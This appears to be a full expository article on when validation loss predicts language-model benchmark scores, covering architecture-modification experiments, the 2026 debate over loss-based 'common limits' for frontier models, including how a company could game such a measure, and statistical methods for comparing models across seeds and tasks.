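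How well validation loss predicts task scores also depends on the validation text. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared the HellaSwag scores of models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4 text, both groups followed the same curve of score against loss. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared to score higher despite a worse loss. This is probably because RedPajama contains much more code, so its models predict code better without being better at HellaSwag. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, changing the validation text reversed which corpus looked better.

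How a test is set up also changes the result. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre and colleagues' models with 200 checkpoints of 20 million to 1 billion parameters from another project, on the tasks both projects used. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one project and followed a clean curve in the other, where the questions had a different number of answer options. Gadre and colleagues' software listed wrong answers as correct on another test, so Lourie, Hu and Cho left it out. BoolQ scores showed a trend in Gadre and colleagues' project but not in the other, whose models covered a narrower range of losses, which is another example of range restriction.

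A later paper from some of the same researchers, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable to loss. It relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data, even when their size, architecture, training settings and tokenizer differ. The same-data condition would reconcile most of the studies. Narang and colleagues and Qin and colleagues each used a single corpus, while the trends on HellaSwag and CoQA that shifted with the validation text come from comparing models trained on two different corpora. But *Small-Scale Experiments* assumes this link between loss and ability and doesn't test it on SuperGLUE.

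Even when the data is fixed, validation loss does not always predict task scores after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varies weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training. A 1-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the two models with the higher losses did noticeably better. The gap of about 0.1 nats between the lowest and highest losses is too large to be noise, so the models must differ in how well they learn from fine-tuning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

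### Tasks that follow loss more closely

Accuracy on some tasks follows loss more closely because of how researchers score those tasks. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) measured the correlation between perplexity and accuracy in models compressed to save memory. It was 0.77 on HellaSwag, 0.75 on PIQA, 0.68 on ARC Easy, 0.62 on ARC Challenge, 0.45 on WinoGrande and 0.20 on BoolQ.

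On HellaSwag, a model picks the ending whose whole text it finds most probable, which is close to what validation loss measures. On BoolQ, it only compares the probabilities of two single tokens. WinoGrande excludes questions that a model could answer from which words tend to occur together, which removes much of the advantage of a model that merely predicts text well. Six tasks are too few to separate these explanations. But BoolQ had a rank correlation of 0.73 with loss in Shazeer's experiment, where the models were fine-tuned, so its weak correlation here is more likely to come from the scoring than from the questions.

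Fine-tuning can also hide differences in loss. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) studies pretraining on data that stays with many separate owners. Its models had clearly different perplexities but almost the same GLUE scores after fine-tuning. The scores stayed between 45.3 and 47.4 even with 90% of the fine-tuning examples removed. The correlation between perplexity and score was −0.28 when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model and 0.42 when they trained only the classifier on top. Training only the classifier leaves the pretrained model unchanged, so the score reflects more of what the model learned in pretraining.

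## Where validation loss gives the wrong ranking

Noise in the task scores could explain most of the disagreements between loss and task scores described so far. A few are too large to be noise, because two models have similar losses but one is far worse at the tasks.

### Outliers among the 52 models

The clearest case in the experiments of Narang and colleagues is transparent attention, which scored 17 points below the baseline on SuperGLUE but translated slightly better. Its validation loss was 1.874, only 0.036 nats above the baseline's. On the line fitted earlier to models near the baseline, that gap corresponds to a drop of about 2 SuperGLUE points. The remaining 15 points are about eleven times the usual scatter around the line.

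Narang and colleagues name two more variants that did worse after pretraining and fine-tuning but no worse at translation. One is a Synthesizer model whose attention weights don't depend on the input. The other is Fixup, which chooses the starting weights so that the network can work without normalisation steps.

The translation models learned their one task from scratch. The SuperGLUE models first learned to fill gaps in web text and then had to adapt to different tasks, which these designs may do badly. Fine-tuning also added dropout, which pretraining had not used, and a design could be unusually sensitive to that. Researchers measure validation loss before fine-tuning, so it can't reflect either problem. The Fixup result is the hardest to interpret because Narang and colleagues trained that variant with a different algorithm and fine-tuned it with a learning rate ten times smaller.

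Loss can also underestimate a model's SuperGLUE score. The same line predicts that the Universal Transformer, which had a very high loss, would score almost 12 points below the baseline, but it was only 1.5 points behind. This is weaker evidence than the transparent attention result, because the line may not hold so far from the baseline and the model was much further behind in the experiment with learned positions.

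### Nineteen modifications at 1.2 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues, whose GEGLU result came up earlier, published the largest recent test of this kind in May 2026. They trained a baseline, a 24-layer decoder with 1.2 billion parameters, and 19 modified versions of it, nearly all proposed since 2020. They trained every version on the same 23 billion tokens in the same order, with the same tokenizer and training settings, which they did not tune for any particular version. All versions needed the same amount of computation to within 0.13%.

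Narang and colleagues had used loss as their main measure. Zhao and colleagues used the average score, without fine-tuning, on twelve tasks, including BoolQ, HellaSwag, MMLU and LAMBADA. To find the noise floor, they trained the baseline with three seeds and got 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53, a standard deviation of 0.21 points. They also trained it on a different make of chip, which changed the average by about 0.01 points.

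Seven of the modifications ended within two standard deviations of the baseline. The table shows the other twelve.

| Modification | What it changes | 12-task average (%) | Gap to baseline (points) | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets below-average attention weights to zero | 49.22 | +0.9 | 4.5 |
| HybridNorm | Normalises before attention and after the feed-forward network | 48.96 | +0.7 | 3.2 |
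| QK-Norm | Normalises the vectors that attention compares | 48.82 | +0.5 | 2.5 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalises both before and after each step | 48.80 | +0.5 | 2.5 |
| ReLU² | Uses a squared ReLU in place of the gate | 48.78 | +0.5 | 2.4 |
| Selective Attention | Learns to reduce the weight of distracting tokens | 48.74 | +0.4 | 2.2 |
| Differential attention | Subtracts one set of attention weights from another | 47.79 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
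| LayerScale | Learns how much each layer contributes | 47.38 | −0.9 | −4.4 |
| HyperConnections | Adds parallel channels between layers | 46.26 | −2.0 | −9.8 |
| AttnRes | Replaces the running sum of layers with attention over them | 42.18 | −6.1 | −29.5 |
| SSMax | Rescales attention scores by a learned factor | 42.08 | −6.2 | −29.9 |
| Sigmoid attention | Computes each attention weight separately | 32.17 | −16.1 | −77.7 |

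After correction for testing 19 modifications, only Softpick and HybridNorm were still significantly better than the baseline. Even these two results may be overstated, because they assume that the noise is exactly 0.21 points, and an estimate from three runs could easily be off by a factor of two. For Softpick, which Zhao and colleagues also trained with three seeds, a test that allows for this uncertainty gives a p-value of 0.0053. That would be good evidence for a single modification chosen in advance, but after correction for 19 modifications the threshold is 0.0026.

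Softpick's gain looks real but is less than one point. Its three runs scored 49.22, 49.05 and 49.31, all above the best baseline run.

### A small rise in loss and a collapse in accuracy

Three of the modifications that failed badly show how loosely loss can follow accuracy:

| Modification | Rise in validation loss (%) | Fall in accuracy (points) | Points lost per 1% of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid attention | 2.4 | 16.1 | 6.7 |
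| SSMax | 3.0 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| AttnRes | 13 | 6.1 | 0.5 |

Sigmoid attention has the best validation loss of the three and AttnRes much the worst, but AttnRes and SSMax tie on accuracy, 10 points ahead of sigmoid attention. Sigmoid attention's score of 32.2% is close to chance, since random answers would average roughly 30% across the twelve tasks, ten of which offer two to four options per question. The model has therefore lost nearly all of the baseline's ability on these tasks, although it predicts text almost as well as the baseline.

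Zhao and colleagues write that a ranking by loss alone would place sigmoid attention and SSMax near the baseline. But sigmoid attention raised the loss by 2.4%, which is large compared with the differences among Shazeer's eight versions, whose losses spanned only 3% from best to worst with a run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.3%. A researcher who ranked by loss would therefore have rejected sigmoid attention, although the loss badly understated how much worse the model was. The ranking would be wrong if such a model also had a small advantage that more than offset the 2.4%, because it would then come out ahead.

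The cause is not obvious. Attention normally uses softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Sigmoid attention gives every earlier token its own weight between 0 and 1, so the weights need not add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues conclude that removing softmax's normalisation across positions didn't help at this size. But SSMax keeps softmax and still lost 6 points, and the weights in Softpick, the best modification in the study, don't add up to 1 either, because it subtracts 1/n from each of the n weights and sets negative results to zero.

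Text length may be part of the explanation. The models were trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, while many of the test questions are only a few dozen tokens long. With sigmoid attention, the total weight depends on the number of tokens attended to, so a model could work well deep into a long sequence and badly near its start. This would have little effect on the average loss. If a model's loss is 0.5 nats worse on the first 50 tokens of each sequence and the same on the other 974, its average rises by only 0.024 nats. Measuring the loss at each position would test this explanation.

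### The same modifications at 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues then trained the baseline and twelve of the modifications at 3 billion parameters, on 60 billion tokens. Three of the thirteen runs diverged, meaning that the numbers in the network grew until training broke down. The three used SSMax, HyperConnections and HybridNorm. HybridNorm had produced one of the two significant gains at 1.2 billion parameters. It failed with all three seeds, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the failures. Different training settings might have prevented them, but with these settings, a researcher who had adopted HybridNorm because of the smaller experiment would have had the larger run fail.

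Of the other nine modifications, seven again scored above the baseline and two again scored below it, but the order of the seven changed. The rank correlation between the two sizes was −0.27, and a combination of QK-Norm and GEGLU, which had been within the noise at 1.2 billion parameters, came first. With seven items, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.79 in either direction, so the negative sign is not meaningful. The change in order is unsurprising, since the gains at the smaller size were all under one point and the noise floor was 0.21.

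The agreement in direction is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the 3-billion-parameter comparisons share a single baseline run. If that run happened to score low, every modification would look better.

### Why similar losses can hide different abilities

Validation loss is an average over all tokens, and a task may depend on only a few of them. If the tokens fall into kinds, with w₁, w₂ and so on the share of each kind and L₁, L₂ and so on the loss on each, then

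L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …

Suppose that predicting 2% of the tokens requires finding a fact stated earlier in the passage, and that the other 98% depend on grammar and common phrases.

| | Loss on the 2% | Loss on the 98% | Validation loss | Probability of the right token when a fact is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.970 | 61% |
| Model B | 2.50 | 1.95 | 1.961 | 8% |

Model B has the lower validation loss because being 0.05 nats better on the ordinary tokens outweighs being 2 nats worse on the rare ones. Model A would probably score much higher on a reading-comprehension task.

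This would explain why validation loss misranks some kinds of change more than others. A new activation function in the feed-forward network, such as Shazeer's gates, probably improves or worsens the prediction of all kinds of token by similar amounts. A change to attention alters how a model collects information from the rest of the passage, which matters much more for some tokens than for others. Zhao and colleagues found the mismatch between loss and accuracy concentrated in changes to the output of attention, and they don't conclude that loss is unreliable in general. For AttnRes, which changes the connections between layers, accuracy was about what its high loss would suggest.

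Zhao and colleagues see their result as a stronger form of one by Tay and colleagues (2023), who compared ten families of architecture, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and found a systematic gap between pretraining perplexity and task performance. Architecture families differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference causes the gap. Zhao and colleagues changed one component at a time and found mismatches several times larger.

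They also cite Liu and colleagues (2023) on models that have equal pretraining loss but perform differently on tasks. Ranking such models by loss would give a tie. Shivagunde and colleagues' measurements, described earlier, suggest one reason for the difference. How sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly helps to predict scores, and two networks with the same loss can differ in this sharpness.

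Researchers often cite early sparse models, in which each token uses only part of the network, as another example. Some of them predicted text well but fine-tuned poorly. Sparsity alone can't be the reason, because in experiments by Narang and colleagues, the sparse designs Switch and mixture of experts beat the baseline both in pretraining and on SuperGLUE.

The causes also differ between experiments. Zhao and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so poor adaptation can't explain the failure of sigmoid attention. It could explain the mismatch for transparent attention, whose loss and translation scores were both close to normal. A team that sees a mismatch can test the pretrained model without fine-tuning. If the model is already weak, fine-tuning isn't the cause.

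### When two losses can't be compared

All these comparisons at least evaluate the models on the same basis, but losses from different papers usually aren't comparable because the tokenizer, the training objective or the held-out text differs.

Validation loss can rank models wrongly when their tokenizers differ, because it is an average per token. Suppose two models each assign a probability of e^−40 to the same 100-byte passage. They predict it equally well, with a total surprisal of 40 nats each. But if the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 20 tokens and the second's into 25, their losses are 2.00 and 1.60 nats per token. If the second model's total surprisal were 44 nats, it would be the worse predictor, but its loss of 1.76 would still be lower. Dividing total surprisal by the number of bytes instead of tokens removes the problem. Both models then need 0.58 bits per byte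 when their surprisal is equal, and the second needs 0.63 when its surprisal is 44 nats.

Validation losses aren't comparable between models trained on different objectives, because the models predict different things. Shazeer's models filled gaps in a text using the words on both sides, while the GPT-2-sized model in *IGLU* predicted each word from the words before it. Their ReLU versions had losses of 1.677 and 2.755, but this difference doesn't show which network is better.

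Validation losses from two papers may not be comparable even when the models share an objective and a corpus. The ReLU baseline of Narang and colleagues has the same architecture as Shazeer's, and both teams pretrained for 524,288 steps on C4 without dropout, but its loss was 1.838 and Shazeer's was 1.677. The gap of 0.161 nats is three times the range of losses across Shazeer's eight versions. It must come from differences in the set-up, such as the release of C4, the held-out sample or the way the software masked spans of text. The lowest loss among the 52 models of Narang and colleagues was 1.758, so a reader who merged the two tables would rank Shazeer's worst version, at 1.683, above all of them, including models with many more parameters.

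### A shared measure for frontier models

These problems became a subject of public debate in November 2026, when OpenAI proposed using loss to compare different companies' most advanced models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues that most progress in AI comes from training better compressors. A model that predicts text well can be used to compress it, since storing a token takes about as many bits as its surprisal. He published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured before any further training.

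According to the news digest *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats per token and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that companies would not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

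Two days later METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The paper reports that the data cover 13 models, tested on one fixed held-out set of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines, which meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 nats per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times faster. At the later rate, a drop as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 takes about six months.

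People disagree about how much the bend means. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a poster on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent slope includes a period of catching up and may not last. gw does not claim to know that this explanation is right, but thinks other explanations should have to improve on it.

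The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) lists several doubts about the loss measurements. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for that. If the newer tokenizer splits code into fewer tokens, uncorrected losses would make the later models look weaker than they are, and part of the flat stretch in the loss curve before 2026 could be an artefact. OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which the post describes as possible but unlikely.

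Validation loss is harder to compare between models from different companies than between models from the same company. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers its loss per token. Under a common limit that did not adjust for this, Anthropic's models would appear closer to the limit than equally good models from OpenAI. Several people at OpenAI replied that the adjustment is easy. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that comparability is a minor obstacle, because a third party could score every company's models on one shared dataset.

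The text in that dataset would still matter. Ord objects that OpenAI measures loss on code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested how much this matters on 19 open-weight models. He measured their losses on web text, code and other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for the tokenizer. The three losses correlated strongly, and his main result barely depended on which one he used.

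Ivanov's models ranged from 8 billion to about a trillion parameters, so the differences in their losses were large enough to show up on any kind of text. This may explain the apparent conflict with Lourie, Hu and Cho, who reversed a comparison between two training corpora by changing the validation text. For two similar models with different amounts of code in their training data, the choice of text could still decide which ranks first.

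### Raising the loss on purpose

A measure that companies use to limit themselves has to withstand attempts to manipulate it. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It can be very capable, but its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, because −ln 0 is infinite. Auditors would notice that quickly. Larsen and colleagues worry more about subtler versions, and about changes made in good faith that make the measure less reliable, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

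A subtle change in training could make a model rank worse by validation loss without reducing its ability. Suppose a company trains its model to put 9.5% of its probability, at every step, on a symbol that never occurs in real text. Every real token then gets 90.5% of the probability it would have had. Since −ln 0.905 is 0.1, the loss rises by 0.1 nats per token, more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Anyone running the model can recover the original predictions exactly by ignoring the symbol and rescaling the other probabilities.

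Zach Stein-Perlman makes a similar objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotaging the loss on a given dataset would be trivial, but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to game. A company can inflate task scores, for example, by training on the questions. Deliberate inflation isn't a concern for researchers comparing their own models, but the calculation still matters to them because a constant error in the probabilities, such as underconfidence, can also raise the loss without changing which answer a model ranks first.

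### Training that the loss does not register

The more serious limitation is that companies train models extensively after pretraining. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on 4 December in reply to Pachocki. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argues that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

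Ranked by loss, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would be nearly equal, but no user would agree. The post on Don't Worry About the Vase observes that the loss hardly changed between these two models, released almost three years apart, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 were also close to each other. It concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training (everything done after pretraining) and from models that reason at length before answering.

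Reasoning at length doesn't lower validation loss because the held-out text is fixed and the model must give a probability for each next token without first writing out any working. On a maths test, the same model can write thousands of tokens before answering. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki acknowledges in a post that such chains of thought don't lower the loss.

Ivanov estimated how much this leaves out. He fitted a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, to two quantities:

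ECI = a − b × (loss of the pretrained model) + c × (release date)

The 19 models all reason before answering, and their release dates span 18 months. The fit explained 90% of the variance in their scores. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about 52% as fast as the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models as a group. Two models with equal pretraining losses but release dates 18 months apart would therefore be tied in a ranking by loss but differ by about 10 points on the index.

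The release date stands in for everything except the loss that improved over time, so the estimate can't be used to separate the effect of better reinforcement learning from that of, for example, pretraining text better suited to the benchmarks. Ivanov also warns that the result may not apply to the leading closed models. It is consistent with what happened at OpenAI, where ability rose for years while the loss stayed flat.

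In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times faster, but two combined measures of capability, ECI and MCI, showed no matching change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes an explanation METR proposed on 5 December. Models may differ in how well they use many output tokens, so a model that is much better at predicting one token at a time may gain less when it can write at length. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

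Loss has nevertheless tracked general impressions of model quality rather well. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, stresses that it measures next-token prediction and not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it still matches perceived performance in practice. Nobody has been able to predict which ability will appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, made that point about OpenAI's chart in a remark that the blog post quotes. The abilities that go with a loss such as 0.70 therefore have to be measured separately.

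## How to report a comparison of models

Suppose a team reports that its new model's SuperGLUE average is half a point above the baseline's. Readers can judge that claim only if the report shows how much the scores vary by chance and which choices the team made after seeing them.

### The procedure

1. **State the claim, the tasks and the smallest difference that matters before training.** A team that picks its tasks afterwards can nearly always find some on which its model wins. The claim also determines what to vary. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) separates two aims. To compare the best model that each architecture can produce, researchers should tune the seed like any other setting. To compare the whole family of models that each architecture produces, they should vary all the hyperparameters, because changing only the seed samples a small slice of the family.

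2. **Give every model the same tuning budget, including the baseline.** The budget is the number of configurations tried and the range they cover. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that benchmarks should cap it, so that results depend less on who has the most computing power. The rule for choosing a checkpoint should also be the same for all models, since the best of many noisy scores is too high.

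3. **Repeat the baseline to find the noise floor.** Each repeat has to redo every random stage that the claim covers. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, point out that reusing one pretrained checkpoint answers a narrower question. A claim about a pretraining recipe therefore needs new pretraining runs as well as new fine-tuning runs.

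4. **Repeat the contenders too.** T5's developers repeated only their baseline and assumed that its variants were equally noisy. That is often reasonable, but two of the variants that Narang and colleagues tested had a loss about 40 times as variable as the median variant's.

5. **Report the mean, the standard deviation and the number of runs.** A score of "73.9 ± 0.4" is ambiguous. If 0.4 is the standard deviation of five runs, the standard error of their mean is only 0.18. Failed runs need a separate count, because a few of them can dominate both figures. If one run in ten fails, five runs will include no failure 59% of the time.

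6. **Publish every task score with the average.** Readers can then see whether a lead comes from four questions on CB. The answers to individual questions are even more useful, because paired tests need them. Knopov and Shvai could analyse 25 BERT models five years after Sellam and colleagues trained them, because the predictions were public.

7. **Report validation loss on the same held-out text beside the scores.** It is the less noisy measure, and a disagreement between the two is worth knowing about. If the tokenizers differ, the loss should be per byte.

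The first step should also settle whether "better on SuperGLUE" means better on average or better on every task, a distinction Dehghani and colleagues make. To test whether a model is better on average, they cite a recommendation to treat the tasks as the sample and apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the tasks by the size of the difference between the two models, then adds up the ranks of the tasks that one model lost. With eight tasks, the result is significant at the 5% level only if the winner's losses have ranks that sum to 3 or less. The winner can therefore lose at most two tasks, and if it loses two, they must be the two with the smallest margins. To test whether a model is better on every task, researchers test each task separately and correct for the number of tests.

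### How many runs

If one run has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). To detect a true difference δ with 80% power at the 5% level, δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times as large as that. Solving for n gives the number of runs per model:

n = 2 × 2.8² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 (σ/δ)²

| Measure | σ | Difference to detect | Runs per model |
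|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE average | 0.42 points | 0.5 points | 11 |
| SuperGLUE average | 0.42 points | 1 point | 3 |
| CB, accuracy only | 2.56 points | 2 points | 26 |
| CB, mean of accuracy and F1 | 2.90 points | 2 points | 33 |
| Validation loss | 0.005 nats | 0.01 nats | 4 |

A 0.01-nat improvement in validation loss corresponds to about half a point of SuperGLUE average on the line fitted earlier to the models of Narang and colleagues. Detecting an improvement of that size would take about 11 runs per model using task scores, or about 4 using loss, and measuring loss requires no fine-tuning. The estimate for task scores uses T5's ten baseline runs, and the estimate for loss uses Shazeer's short runs.

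The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when n is small, because it treats σ as known. A t-test, which allows for the uncertainty in σ, would have only about 65% power in the last row with four runs per model, and more than 80% with six.

A wrong estimate of σ matters more. In the results of Narang and colleagues, two rows that seem to describe the same baseline differ by 2.5 points, which suggests a σ of about 1.8 points. Detecting a half-point difference between models would then take around 200 runs per model.

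Researchers can estimate σ from a pilot, a small first batch of runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, suggests about ten seeds. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend at least 20, because small pilots tend to understate the spread. In one of their examples, the correct σ gives a sample size of 17 runs per algorithm, but a plausible underestimate from a pilot of five gives only 7. They also compared two groups of five reinforcement-learning runs and found a significant difference (p = 0.031), even though both groups used the same algorithm.

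Pretraining budgets rarely allow twenty pilot runs. Knopov and Shvai tested a correction for smaller pilots on 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. They drew a pilot of five runs per method, calculated how many runs they needed for 80% power, and drew that many new ones. The tests detected the difference only 60 to 66% of the time. Replacing the pilot variance with the upper end of its 80% confidence bound raised the rate to 78–80% but took about one and a half times as many runs in total. With five pilot runs of each of two models, the bound multiplies the variance by 1.74, so the 11 runs in the table would become 19.

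### Claiming that two models are equal

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two models are equally good, since the test may have had too few runs. Knopov and Shvai fix a margin δ in advance and declare two methods equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval of the difference lies inside it. This takes slightly more runs than detecting a difference of the same size. If the two methods are truly equal, it takes about 17.1 (σ/δ)² runs per method, or about 12 for a margin of half a point on the SuperGLUE average.

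An earlier study by Knopov compared two training methods with two runs each and failed to establish equivalence. A later analysis estimated that the experiment had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence, even if the methods were identical.

On RTE, the accuracy of the 25 BERT models had a standard deviation of 6.1 points. Showing that two recipes are within one point of each other would take 636 runs of each, and showing that they are within five points would still take 27. With this much noise, RTE can't be used to show that two similar models are equal.

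### Seeds and questions together

More seeds reduce the noise from training but not the sampling error from the choice of test questions. Suppose the choice of COPA's 100 questions contributes 3 points to the standard error of the difference between two recipes, and training noise has T5's standard deviation of 2.74 points. With n runs of each recipe, the total standard error is √(2 × 2.74²/n + 3²), which is 4.9 points for one run, 3.5 for five and 3.1 for 25. It never falls below 3, so a claim about COPA-like questions in general needs more questions.

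Sellam and colleagues handle both kinds of error with a bootstrap that redraws the seeds and the questions. In this small example, two models with three seeds each answer five questions, and 1 marks a right answer:

| Model and seed | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, seed 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, seed 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, seed 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, seed 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
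| B, seed 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, seed 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A gets 10 of 15 answers right and B gets 8, so A leads by 13 percentage points. Each bootstrap step draws, with replacement, three seeds for A, three seeds for B and one set of five questions for both models. One draw might take seeds 1, 1 and 3 for A, seeds 2, 3 and 3 for B, and questions 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5. A then gets 14 of 15 right and B gets 9, a lead of 33 points. Another might take seeds 2, 2 and 3 for A, seeds 1, 1 and 2 for B, and questions 1, 3, 3, 5 and 5, which puts B ahead by 7 points.

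After a thousand or more draws, the middle 95% of the leads form the confidence interval, and the share of draws in which B leads is the p-value for the claim that A is better. Sellam and colleagues add that each draw should use the same seeds for both models if they start from the same pretrained checkpoints, and should average over fine-tuning runs if each pretrained model has several. A natural extension to the SuperGLUE average is to redraw the questions within each task and recompute all eight scores. For MultiRC, each draw should take whole paragraphs.

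The method is unreliable with very few runs. In simulations by Knopov and Shvai with two runs per method and strong seed noise, its 95% intervals contained the true difference 84% of the time. With five to eight runs, they did so 94 to 95% of the time. Intervals made by redrawing only the questions contained the true difference about 53% of the time, and extra runs only made them narrower.

The intervals can also be too wide. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021), a paper on analyzing brain and model data, explains that a bootstrap over two factors counts the noise specific to each combination of the two three times. Redrawing only the seeds or only the questions counts that noise once. Doubling the sum of the two single-factor variances and subtracting the two-factor variance therefore counts each source of variance once.

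For fewer than 20 runs, Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both models are equally noisy. With fewer than ten runs, the bootstrap over seeds reported false differences in their data about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate. But a t-test on run averages treats the questions as fixed, so researchers who use it should say that the result applies to this set of questions.

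### Testing many models at once

If 19 modifications all do nothing, and each test has a 5% chance of finding a false gain, the chance of at least one false gain is

1 − 0.95^19 = 0.62

The calculation assumes independent tests. Tests that share a baseline are not quite independent, but the risk is still far above 5%. Zhao and colleagues used the calculated figure to justify correcting the results for their 19 modifications.

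The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.05/19 = 0.0026. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Holm's version gives the same guarantee and is slightly less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/19, the second with 0.05/18 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

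The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false results among those that pass. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05/19, finds the largest p-value below its limit, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values.

The six smallest p-values of Zhao and colleagues pass every method. The next six show where the methods differ:

| Place | Modification | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
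|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | HybridNorm | 0.0014 | 0.0026 | 0.0038 | 0.0184 |
| 8 | QK-Norm | 0.0121 | 0.0026 | 0.0042 | 0.0211 |
| 9 | Sandwich Norm | 0.0142 | 0.0026 | 0.0045 | 0.0237 |
| 10 | Differential attention | 0.0142 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 | 0.0263 |
| 11 | ReLU² | 0.0184 | 0.0026 | 0.0056 | 0.0289 |
| 12 | Selective Attention | 0.0321 | 0.0026 | 0.0063 | 0.0316 |

In this group, only HybridNorm is significant under the Bonferroni and Holm corrections. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the first five are significant, including differential attention, which made results worse. Selective Attention narrowly misses the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff.

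The less strict method suits a first screening, where a false gain leads only to a few extra runs. A recommendation to other researchers should rest on a result that passes the Bonferroni or Holm correction. In either case, the number of tests includes every test the team ran, including any it doesn't report.

### Ranks and ties

A confidence interval for each model's rank shows whether its place in a numbered list is meaningful. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse. The table gives these intervals for Shazeer's eight versions, using standard deviations of 0.42 points for the suite average and 0.005 nats for the loss. Two versions differ significantly if they are at least about 1.2 points apart in suite average or 0.014 nats apart in loss.

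| Version | Suite average | Possible ranks | Loss | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 74.56 | 1–5 | 1.636 | 1–4 |
| GEGLU | 73.96 | 1–6 | 1.633 | 1–3 |
| GLU | 73.95 | 1–6 | 1.663 | 5 |
| Bilinear | 73.81 | 1–7 | 1.648 | 2–4 |
| ReGLU | 73.66 | 1–7 | 1.645 | 1–4 |
| GELU | 72.98 | 2–8 | 1.679 | 6–8 |
| ReLU | 72.76 | 4–8 | 1.677 | 6–8 |
| Swish | 72.40 | 6–8 | 1.683 | 6–8 |

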